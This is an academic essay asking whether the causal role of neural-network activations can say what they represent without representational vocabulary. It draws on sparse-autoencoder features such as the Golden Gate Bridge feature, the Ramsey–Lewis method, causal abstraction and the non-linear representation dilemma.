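# Can functional role say what neural activations represent without the vocabulary of representation?

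## Activations, features and the words used to describe them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes and look for structure that a person can understand. They usually report what they find in representational vocabulary, such as "represents", "refers to", "is about" and "stands for". For example, they say that one pattern of numbers stands for a bridge, another for the language of a passage, and another for the suspicion that somebody is testing the model.

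Philosophers have disputed for much longer what makes a statement of this kind true, whether it concerns a brain state, a word or a map. A popular answer appeals to functional role, meaning a state's typical causes, its interactions with other states, and its effects. If that answer is right, we should be able to describe the causes and effects without using the word "represents". Engineers have had little need to settle the matter. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that machine learning mostly uses the word operationally, with no full account of what determines a representation's content. But the question now matters more. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, inquiries into a model's misconduct often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

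### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an identifying number. For each token, the network starts with a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats it as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at any internal point are called activations.

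Researchers first hoped to interpret the entries of such lists (the "neurons") one at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they turned to combinations. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for lay readers, gives a toy example with three neurons. Suppose that thinking of cats produces average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35. An arrow from zero to that point defines a direction in three-dimensional space. For any new passage, a researcher can then measure how far the activations lie along the arrow by multiplying them by the cat values, entry by entry, and adding the products. A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction like this one, that researchers treat as one unit and label.

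Researchers most often justify a feature's label by the inputs that activate the feature. They run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which the feature's value is highest, and look for what these have in common. With a probe, researchers start with a label, such as "the model will refuse this request", and train a small classifier to predict from the activations whether the label applies. In an intervention, they set the feature to a chosen value in the middle of a computation and observe how the output changes.

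Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to show how limited a conclusion each finding supports by itself. A successful probe shows that researchers can decode refusal from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, because some earlier state may cause both the activations and the refusal. A successful intervention shows that a change at this point changes refusal on the prompts the researchers tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. All of this evidence concerns the model's inputs, its outputs, and what researchers can predict from the activations in between, so functional role seems a promising way to explain what the labels mean.

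### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature dates from May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took apart the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. They worked on the residual stream halfway through the network. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few ingredients out of a very large stock:

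$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here **x** is the list of activations and **x̂** is its reconstruction. Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, one per feature, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of that feature on the current input. The autoencoder learns the directions, the weights **w**ᵢ and the constants **b** and *c*ᵢ. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The largest set had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

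Feature 31,164,353 had its highest values almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues also fed the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and each time this one had the highest average value of any feature. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Its values were weaker on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well roughly a thousand passages fitted the label, and it rated passages with strong activations very highly and those with weak activations lower. The label describes only the feature's highest values, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the feature is active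 at all.

Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its highest observed value. The model would normally say that it had no physical form, but when asked about its form during this intervention, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to the transcript Anthropic published. The company put the altered model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, the accompanying note from Anthropic, describes how the model responded to other requests. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

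The label was based only on the inputs that activated the feature, yet it correctly predicted what would happen when researchers switched the feature on where it was normally off. That is good evidence that the feature has a causal role in the network. Anthropic went further and called such features likely "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". The dispute is over whether saying that a feature "represents" something adds anything to a description of its causal role.

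Sparse autoencoders remain in use, along with relatives called transcoders and crosscoders that follow features through or across layers. Newer methods don't rely on a set of features. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined in *Circuits Updates*, uses a linear map at each layer to read out concepts as tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns activations into English prose. Single neurons are also candidates for interpretable units again. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic than outsiders. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has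 moved away from its old goal of fully decomposing a model into interpretable parts.

### Vehicle and content

Anthropic's note on the altered model introduces features as "concepts" that activate when the model reads relevant text. A sentence or two later, it describes the bridge concept as a "specific combination of neurons". A concept and a combination of neurons are different sorts of thing, so the meaning of "feature" has changed.

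Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents, including how it represents things as being. On a paper map, the blue line is a vehicle and the course of the river is its content. For the bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in activation space, or the strength of the activations along it, and the content (if it has one) is the bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction because it separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which parts of the model do the representing.

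Researchers have long used "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in its input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and those features are in the picture of the dog. Nelson Elhage and colleagues used the word in both ways in 2022.

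Papers from 2026 also disagree about what a feature is. Joshi and colleagues list four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, linear directions, the elements of an autoencoder's dictionary, and the components of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task). They use the word for any subspace of a layer's representation space, whether or not it has a human meaning. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts and causally affects the presence or expression of some concept. Joshi and colleagues can therefore identify a feature by numbers alone and then ask whether it represents anything, while the other definition requires naming an associated concept first.

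It is also unclear how many vehicles a network has. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder of the 2024 study corresponded to two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Williams and colleagues doubt that one of these counts must be the true one, and suggest judging each decomposition by what it helps researchers predict, explain or change. If they are right, a theory of content has to work for vehicles that researchers pick out partly for convenience.

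### One feature, three descriptions

A numerical description uses only numbers, weights and token identifiers. Roughly, the bridge feature's value is calculated by multiplying the list **x** at the middle layer by the weights **w**, adding the constant *c*, and replacing a negative result with zero. The value is large after certain sequences of identifiers and zero after most others. Adding a large multiple of **d** to **x** raises the probabilities of certain identifiers. With enough patience, one could extend this description to every step of the computation. Someone who had the full description could calculate the probability of each next token without knowing that San Francisco exists.

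An object description can refer to bridges, cameras and people, but it still can't use representational vocabulary. The obvious first attempt is to say that the feature fires on text that mentions the bridge, but "mentions" is already a semantic word. A text mentions the bridge only if something in it refers to the bridge, so this description explains what an activation is about by relying on what a text is about. The same problem arises when researchers say that the feature responds to a *picture* of the bridge. It also arises when they say that the concept of the bridge is "present in the context", because a paragraph contains a word for the bridge and not the bridge itself.

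The slip is easy to make even in a careful definition. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, by which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. But an instance of the concept of coffee is some coffee, and text contains only words about coffee.

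A better description seems manageable for images: the feature fires on pixel values that result from light travelling from the bridge into a lens, although a drawing from memory needs a longer explanation. For text, one option is to list the strings that excite the feature, quoting them without relying on their meaning. This is sometimes more accurate than a semantic label. In the open model Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues examined a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" and found that it fires on the token "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee shop". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", as the string description predicts but nobody would have expected from the label.

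The bridge feature is harder to describe without semantic words, because no single string appears in all six of those Wikipedia sentences and the list has no obvious end. Its members belong together because speakers use them to refer to the same bridge, which is the fact that the list was supposed to avoid stating. We could instead describe the feature causally, as firing on text that people wrote because of their dealings with the bridge, or with others who had dealt with it. This description contains no semantic words, but it covers far too much text, including a commuter's complaint about fog. Theories that add information and history to causal role aim to narrow it to the right texts.

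Effects, like causes, have to be described without the vocabulary of representation. This rules out saying that the model talks about the bridge. We can still say that it emits the string "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", or that a person who acted on its advice about the ten dollars would end up in a car on the bridge.

A defender of functional role could reply that nobody doubts that English words refer to things, so we can use that fact to explain a network. This seems fair if the aim is only to understand activations. But the explanation of what the network represents then depends on what human words represent, which still has to be explained.

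The short description is the representational one, that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. People differ in how much they mean by this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes several usages, and on the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Most philosophers require more, above all that a state can misrepresent, which it does when its content doesn't fit the case at hand. Suppose the feature fires at full strength on a passage about a bridge in Lisbon. In an object description, this is just one more thing that excites the feature, but someone who says that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge can add that the network has made a mistake.

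### What the question can mean

To ask whether functional role can do without representational vocabulary is to ask at least three things, and a person may answer them differently.

The question may be whether "this feature represents the bridge" means the same as some statement about what activates the feature and what the feature causes. If it does, nobody who understood both statements could accept the one about role and still wonder whether the feature represents the bridge. Joshi and colleagues accept that one can decode refusal from a layer but deny that this alone shows that the model represents refusal there, so they evidently see a difference between the two claims. A richer statement about role might still mean the same as the claim about representation.

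The question may instead be whether facts about functional role settle what a network represents. One set of facts can settle another even when the sentences that describe them differ in meaning. Facts about hydrogen and oxygen settle whether a glass contains water, though people understood the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry. If two networks could have the same functional role and still represent different things, role would not settle representation. Whether they could depends partly on whether role includes a network's relations to things outside it. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained on text about the bridge in San Francisco and the other on word-for-word identical text about a duplicate bridge on another planet. If role includes only what happens inside a network, the two have the same role, and anyone who thinks they represent different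 bridges has to deny that role settles what they represent.

The final question is whether researchers could, in practice, stop using representational words without losing anything in prediction, explanation or the ability to say that something has gone wrong. This question is more independent of the others than it looks. Chemists gave up the word "phlogiston" without first finding a synonym, so a vocabulary can be dropped even if nobody can translate it. Conversely, physics may settle every fact about a traffic jam while traffic engineers still need to talk about cars. A definition of representation in terms of causal role, if it were correct, would answer the question about meaning and therefore the one about the facts, but it would leave open whether researchers could do their daily work using the definition in place of the word.

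## Defining what an activation represents by its causal role alone

Any definition of representation by causal role seems circular. A description of what a representing state does will soon mention other representing states that it interacts with, so the definition uses the word it is meant to define. The standard solution comes from the philosophers Frank Ramsey, who wrote about scientific theories in the 1920s, and David Lewis, who turned Ramsey's idea into a method of definition in the early 1970s.

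### The Ramsey–Lewis method

A thermostat can illustrate the steps. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. We begin by writing a theory that uses the problematic words freely. One state of the thermostat represents the room's temperature, and another represents the temperature the room should have. The first state rises and falls with the room's temperature, a person sets the second by turning a dial, and the two states together switch on the heating whenever the first is below the second.

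Next we put variables in place of the two representational descriptions. This leaves "*x* rises and falls with the temperature of the room, a person sets *y* by turning a dial, and *x* and *y* together switch on the heating whenever *x* is below *y*". Call this T(*x*, *y*). Then we claim that something plays these roles:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\;T(x, y)$$

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory. Lewis added that, by definition, representing the room's temperature is being the *x* in the only pair of thermostat states that satisfies T. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the curvature of a metal strip and the position of a screw satisfy T, so the curvature represents the temperature. The theory can harmlessly characterise each state partly by its relation to the other, because both representational descriptions are eliminated together.

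The remaining words, such as "dial" and "heating", are ones people understood before they had the theory, though Lewis did not require them to name observable things. But the method removes only the words that somebody has replaced with variables. If a theory of the Golden Gate Bridge feature includes the clause "the feature fires on text that mentions the bridge", the word "mentions" will remain in the resulting definition.

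The best argument for the method is how well it separates beliefs from goals. Chalmers argues that safety work needs more than a list of the concepts active in an AI system, because the same concepts would be active whether the system believes that banks often deny loans to some group or has this as a goal. It is hard to see how the two cases could differ except in causal role. In the thermostat, the belief-like state changes when the world changes, while the goal-like state stays fixed and the machine changes the world to match it.

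Lewis wanted to do the same for a whole person. As Chalmers recounts, Lewis imagined somebody called Karl and asked how, given all the physical facts about Karl, we could "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all of them about a neural network, so Lewis's method should work there if it works anywhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing resources limit what researchers can record and change in a network.

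### Conceptual-role semantics

Lewis's method needs a theory to start from, and a theory of words and thoughts has to be much longer than three clauses. Conceptual-role semantics is a proposal about what that theory should contain. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) defines conceptual-role semantics as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes what a thought would have caused in other circumstances, as well as what it does cause.

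Gilbert Harman defended a broad version of this view, in which a concept's content depends on its role in perception, inference and the reasoning that leads to action. Logical words are the easiest case. If a person infers "P" and "Q" from "P and Q", and infers "P and Q" from "P" and "Q" together, then the person has something that plays the role of "and", whatever it sounds like and whichever neurons are involved.

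Hartry Field made the idea precise in 1977 with the help of subjective probabilities. Two sentences *A* and *B* have the same conceptual role for a person if

$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C) \quad \text{for every sentence } C,$$

so that whatever the person might learn would leave them equally confident of both. Somebody who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star can give the two names different roles, although both refer to Venus. Field concluded that role is only part of meaning, and he kept reference as another part. A language model also computes conditional probabilities, but they are probabilities that a token comes next, not that a sentence is true, so we can't simply read Field's roles off its output.

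Such accounts appeal to anyone who wants to explain thought without presupposing it. Block notes that the computational version of functionalism analyzes thought into operations "so stupid" that nobody could accuse the analysis of begging the question. But a state's complete causal role is too broad to define what the state represents, because it includes effects that have nothing to do with what the state is about. The published version of *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) gives the example of happy thoughts, which may strengthen a person's immune system. Similarly, an activation might warm the chip.

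Block therefore defines conceptual roles as functional roles minus their non-semantic causes and effects. This is awkward for a reduction, because "non-semantic" is a semantic word. A reductionist has to pick out the relevant causes and effects another way, perhaps by listing perception, inference and action. But then inference needs a causal description too, and the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom would say it can't have one, since inferring involves following rules.

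Accounts of functional role also differ on how far a role extends. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, distinguishes short-armed roles, which stop at the skin, from long-armed roles, which extend to the things a person perceives and acts on. Harman's roles are long-armed. Block preferred short-armed roles, with a separate account of how the states inside a person relate to the world. For a language model, the natural boundary is at the token identifiers that go in and the probabilities that come out.

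### Three words about a bridge, three words about an illness

The length of the arms already matters in a network with a single unit. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ each be 1 if a certain word occurs in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. The unit computes

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

and adds 2*h* to the score of one possible output. With one active input *h* is 0, with two it is 1, and with three it is 2, so the score goes up by 0, 2 or 4. The unit ignores a single stray word and responds to a cluster.

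The same network can be built twice with different words. In one copy, the input words are "toll", "cable" and "tower", and the output is "bridge". In the other, the inputs are "fever", "cough" and "rash", and the output is "doctor". Each copy has its own vocabulary, numbered from 1, so in both copies words 1, 2 and 3 raise the score of word 4. The numerical descriptions and the short-armed roles are identical, yet any researcher would label the unit "bridge" in the first copy and "illness" in the second.

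The smallest addition that lets us tell the networks apart is the two lists of spellings. Even someone who reads no English could use them to do this. But that person could know that one unit responds to the letters t-o-l-l without knowing that it has anything to do with bridges, so the spellings distinguish the units without supplying their labels. Spellings are also ambiguous, since "cable" appears in passages about television too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the same point with "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and argues that only the speaker's intention settles which.

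To get the labels, we have to connect the spellings with bridges and illnesses, and a long-armed role does this causally. People who build, cross or pay for bridges produce passages in which "toll", "cable" and "tower" occur together, while people who are ill, or who treat the ill, produce passages with different spellings. Some people who read the outputs then drive to the river, and others make an appointment. This description uses no representational words, but everything in it that separates a bridge unit from an illness unit lies outside the network, in what English speakers do.

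Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept this as enough. They hold that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, that language models lack these intentions, and that relations among concepts, such as conceptual roles, can't make up for the lack. If they are right about intentions, the reductionist must also define those intentions by causal role, because an intention to refer to a bridge is itself about a bridge.

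A defender of short-arm roles can also object that the example is too small. In a trained model, words for bridges are connected to words for rivers, traffic and steel, while words for illnesses have different connections, and a different number of them. Probably nobody could swap the two families without changing the numerical description. This is a good reply, and every feature of a large model may well have a unique place in the whole. But the reply makes the content of each feature depend on the rest of the network, and it assumes that a sufficiently intricate pattern of connections can determine that a feature is about bridges without any help from outside.

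### Holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that if a state's content depends on all of its connections, any difference in connections is a difference in content. Two people who disagree about dogs connect "dog" with different things, so they wouldn't have the same concept of a dog, and it would be unclear what they disagree about. Following W. V. Quine, Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to solve this by singling out the important connections and counting only those. The problem is worse in a language model, because a single training step changes nearly all the weights. Taken strictly, this view would mean that no feature keeps its content from one step to the next.

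The usual reply is that contents can be similar without being identical, and that similar roles give similar contents. Fodor and Lepore object that we can't tell whether my "dog" state resembles yours in being connected to "animal" without already knowing which of your states means "animal".

There is a way round this objection for networks. Around 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, gave different networks the same colours, and compared the distances between the resulting activations. If red lies near orange and far from blue in both networks, the two are alike in that respect, and this can be established without matching or labelling their units. The comparison works because the shared colours determine which activations correspond, so it again depends on a connection at the edge of the network. I think this answers the objection for most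 practical purposes, except that similarity comes in degrees, whereas "both models represent the bridge" sounds like a yes-or-no claim.

### Newman's objection

Relying on intricate patterns has another problem, which the mathematician Max Newman identified in 1928. Bertrand Russell had proposed that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things whose nature we don't know. Newman objected that this would be knowledge of almost nothing, because given enough objects, some relation always arranges them in the required pattern.

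There is a relation that puts a spoon, the moon and a sneeze in a row, namely the one that holds between the spoon and the moon, between the moon and the sneeze, and between nothing else. But we learn from this only that there are three objects. Russell conceded the point.

Ramsey sentences look vulnerable to the same objection, since they are also claims that something or other fits a pattern. One such claim might be that some relation pairs the values 0, 1 and 2 of the unit *h* with things in the world, so that higher values go with greater things. One relation that fits pairs them with a mild, a severe and a fatal illness, and another pairs them with three bridges in order of increasing length. Both relations exist, because a relation in this sense is just a set of pairs.

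The reply is that Lewis's method leaves some words in place. The Ramsey sentence for the thermostat still contains "switch on", which describes a causal relation. A spoon and a sneeze don't switch on the heating, however we pair them. As long as we keep causal words, the sentence could be false of a given machine, so it isn't trivial.

Philosophers of computation had a similar exchange. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program takes no more than a mapping from physical states to program states, then almost anything runs almost any program. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. David Chalmers answered in the 1990s, as Geiger and colleagues describe, that the system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computational state, and that these must have the right causal relations to one another. A wall does not meet these conditions.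 This seems to me the right answer to Searle's example, but it leaves open who decides what the parts of a system are.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Interpretability researchers now have a precise test for whether the causal relations in a network match those in a simpler description. One task they use comes from research on chimpanzees and infants. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps. It sets *B*₁ to 1 if the first pair matches, sets *B*₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if *B*₁ equals *B*₂. Researchers can then test whether a network that can do the task contains anything that works like *B*₂.

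To find out, researchers perform an interchange intervention, which takes two inputs. In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". In the source input, the second pair matches. The researchers run the network on the source and record the activations they suspect correspond to *B*₂. They then run it on the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones. In the algorithm, the same swap changes *B*₂ from 0 to 1 and the answer from "no" to "yes". The swap succeeds if the network's answer is also "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. If they agree after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

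Geiger and colleagues chose weights by hand for a network where this works perfectly. Two of its units compute max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃), where *x*₃ and *x*₄ are the numbers for the second pair of objects. Both units are zero when the numbers are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. So *B*₂ corresponds to whether the two units have the same value. On this account, the two units together represent that the second pair matches, because they have the causal relations that *B*₂ has in the algorithm.

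This is the most convincing version of the reduction, but it depends on the inputs and outputs already having contents. Geiger and colleagues assume, for instance, that *x*₃ stands for a smiling face. We had to add the same assumption to distinguish the bridge unit from the illness unit. Given that assumption, causal role does seem to determine the content of the states in between.

In an earlier study, Geiger's group found no set of units that corresponded to *B*₂ in a network that had learned the task, but they did find a suitable part after rotating the space of activations. In general, researchers transform the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called the alignment map, swap some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. They usually find the map by training it to make as many swaps as possible succeed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*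 (2026) explains that the definition must also specify where in the network each variable is, because an algorithm and a network can agree under interventions even when the variables' locations are not settled. Researchers therefore assign each variable its own block of coordinates, with no overlap.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a modest change of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

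- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are countable.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
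- The network answers correctly on every input.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the type of network behind language models) with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1.

The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations at a layer identify the input. A complicated enough map can give each set of activations a different number in every one of the new coordinates, so each coordinate alone identifies the input, and we can read the value of any variable we like from it. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs usually creates a combination that no input produces by itself. We can choose which activations the map turns such a combination back into, so we pick ones that lead to whatever answer the algorithm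 requires. The network need not have worked like *B*₂, because the algorithm's answers were built into the map.

So a causal form of Newman's objection still applies. The reply to Newman was that causal relations are not arbitrary, and that holds here because the swapped activations do cause the outputs. But the choice of what to count as a part of the network is arbitrary.

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find one, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train them. Their first network had three layers of 16 units and got over 99% of the answers right on the task with two pairs. With rotations, the swaps succeeded much less often in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network computes the matches. But with a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached more than 80% even on an untrained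 network with random weights.

The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompt introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person Kristi gave a mango to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test chooses the name by checking whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters ever learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached close to 100% on models of every size before any training, when none of them could do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

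The maps failed for one algorithm for the first task, which copies the first object and works out the answer directly from there. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because a map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but not 1.28 million. Geiger and colleagues write as though reversible networks had failed to learn the required maps in general, but they failed only for this algorithm.

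The test has almost no content if researchers allow every map. But if they allow only linear maps, they assume that networks encode information linearly, and there are apparent exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues are less persuaded by such cases, and as of 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model realises non-linearly.

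### Which maps to allow

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only somebody with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, each kind of experiment on a network leaves a class of explanations that it can't separate. Unrestricted swaps leave a very large class, and to shrink it, researchers need either an assumption or an experiment that can separate more of the explanations.

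Limiting the form of the map is the simplest assumption. Researchers may allow only rotations, or only linear maps that never lengthen a list of activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds the second limit into its definition of a representation. A reductionist can accept these restrictions because they involve only numbers. They can also be justified without using the word "represents". Much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results, so the next layer could easily use information that a linear map can extract.

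New inputs provide a better test of an alignment map. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names. On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even the complex maps now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The test therefore separated a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which accuracy on familiar names could not do. Geiger and colleagues give a general argument for such tests. If a child really compares pairs the way the algorithm does, we expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down as well as with faces. If a map only contains the answers for old inputs, we have no reason to expect it to work on new ones.

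Geiger and colleagues mention two further options. One is to count only "natural" parts of a system as vehicles, which requires an account of naturalness. The other is to start from an independent theory of content and allow only the maps that agree with it. A reductionist can't use the second option, because the maps were supposed to help define content.

Linear maps are not safe either, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*. Suppose that a model has a coordinate *g* that is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one, and that *g* has no effect on the verb. Another coordinate, *n*, is −0.5 after any singular subject, and the verb becomes plural if *n* is above 0. A researcher now chooses the new coordinates *u* = *g* + *n* and *v* = *g* − *n*, which is a perfectly respectable linear map. With "the man" as the base, *u* is −1.5 and *v* is −0.5.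 With "the woman" as the source, *u* is 0.5. Copy this value of *u* into the base and transform back:

$$n = \frac{u - v}{2} = \frac{0.5 + 0.5}{2} = 0.5$$

The verb becomes plural. The researcher's map created the only link between gender and number, but the result makes it look as if the model has a variable that gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found parasites in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A version of Pythia with a billion parameters seemed to follow the absurd rule about feminine subjects. In Llama 3.1, they targeted a more plausible variable, the "carry the one" step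 in adding two-digit numbers. The swaps changed the tens digit as they should, but when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use those dimensions, but not quite proof, because models sometimes compensate for damage.

The obvious remedy is to require that the direction that responds to the input also lead to the output when nobody intervenes. This is hard to state exactly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two conditions they consider sufficient for two directions to operate independently. One is that moving along the first direction does not affect where the second changes the output, which anyone can check numerically. The other is that the directions concern conceptually distinct things, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb. A reductionist can use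 only the numerical condition, because we must already know what the directions are about to apply the other.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, since each map gives researchers a way to control the network. But they think that causal role alone is not enough when an explanation has to cover new inputs or further training, and that we then need to know how the system learns. A defender of conceptual roles can fairly answer that new inputs are already part of the role, because Block's roles include what would have happened in other circumstances. But the role does not include how the network acquired it, since two networks with different pasts can behave identically from now on.

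## Adding information, use and history to causal role

If identical networks can contain a "bridge" unit in one copy and an "illness" unit in the other, the difference in what the units represent must come from outside the networks. Most philosophers who want a physical account of content therefore supplement a state's causal role with relations between the state and the world. They mainly use four: the state carries information about something, the rest of the system uses that information, evolution or training preserved the state because of an effect it had, and relations among several states mirror relations among things outside the system. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) say that in such accounts, the relations that give the most basic states their content must not involve anything that already has meaning.

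An account also has to allow for mistakes. Suppose an image classifier has a state that normally fires on dogs, and one evening it fires on a fox. We would naturally say that the classifier mistook the fox for a dog, but the account has to explain what makes this a mistake rather than the correct response of a state that stands for "dog or fox at dusk". *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, uses the example of a "horse" state that fires on a cow at night, and gives the difficulty its philosophical name, the disjunction problem. Researchers face it whenever a feature fires on two kinds of thing, because the feature may have two meanings or a single meaning that the network sometimes applies wrongly.

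### Information

One variable carries information about another when the two are statistically dependent. People often explain this by saying that knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that "knowledge" and "uncertainty" are words for mental states, which have no place in a definition meant for the inside of a network, and uses the formula from information theory:

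$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z), \qquad H(R) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

Here *R* is the state and *Z* is what it may carry information about. *H*(*R*), the entropy of *R*, is zero if *R* always has the same value and increases as *R* is spread more evenly over its possible values. *H*(*R* | *Z*) is the average entropy of *R* among cases that share a value of *Z*. These quantities depend only on frequencies, so "about" in "information about" does not presuppose representation.

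The view that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose that 90 of a thousand pictures show dogs, 10 show foxes at dusk and 900 show neither, and that the "dog" state fires on exactly the hundred pictures of dogs and foxes. It carries 0.39 bits of information about whether a picture shows a dog and 0.47 bits about whether a picture shows a dog or a fox at dusk, which is the most that a state firing on a tenth of the pictures can carry about anything. On this view, the state represents dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, so firing on a fox at dusk counts as correct.

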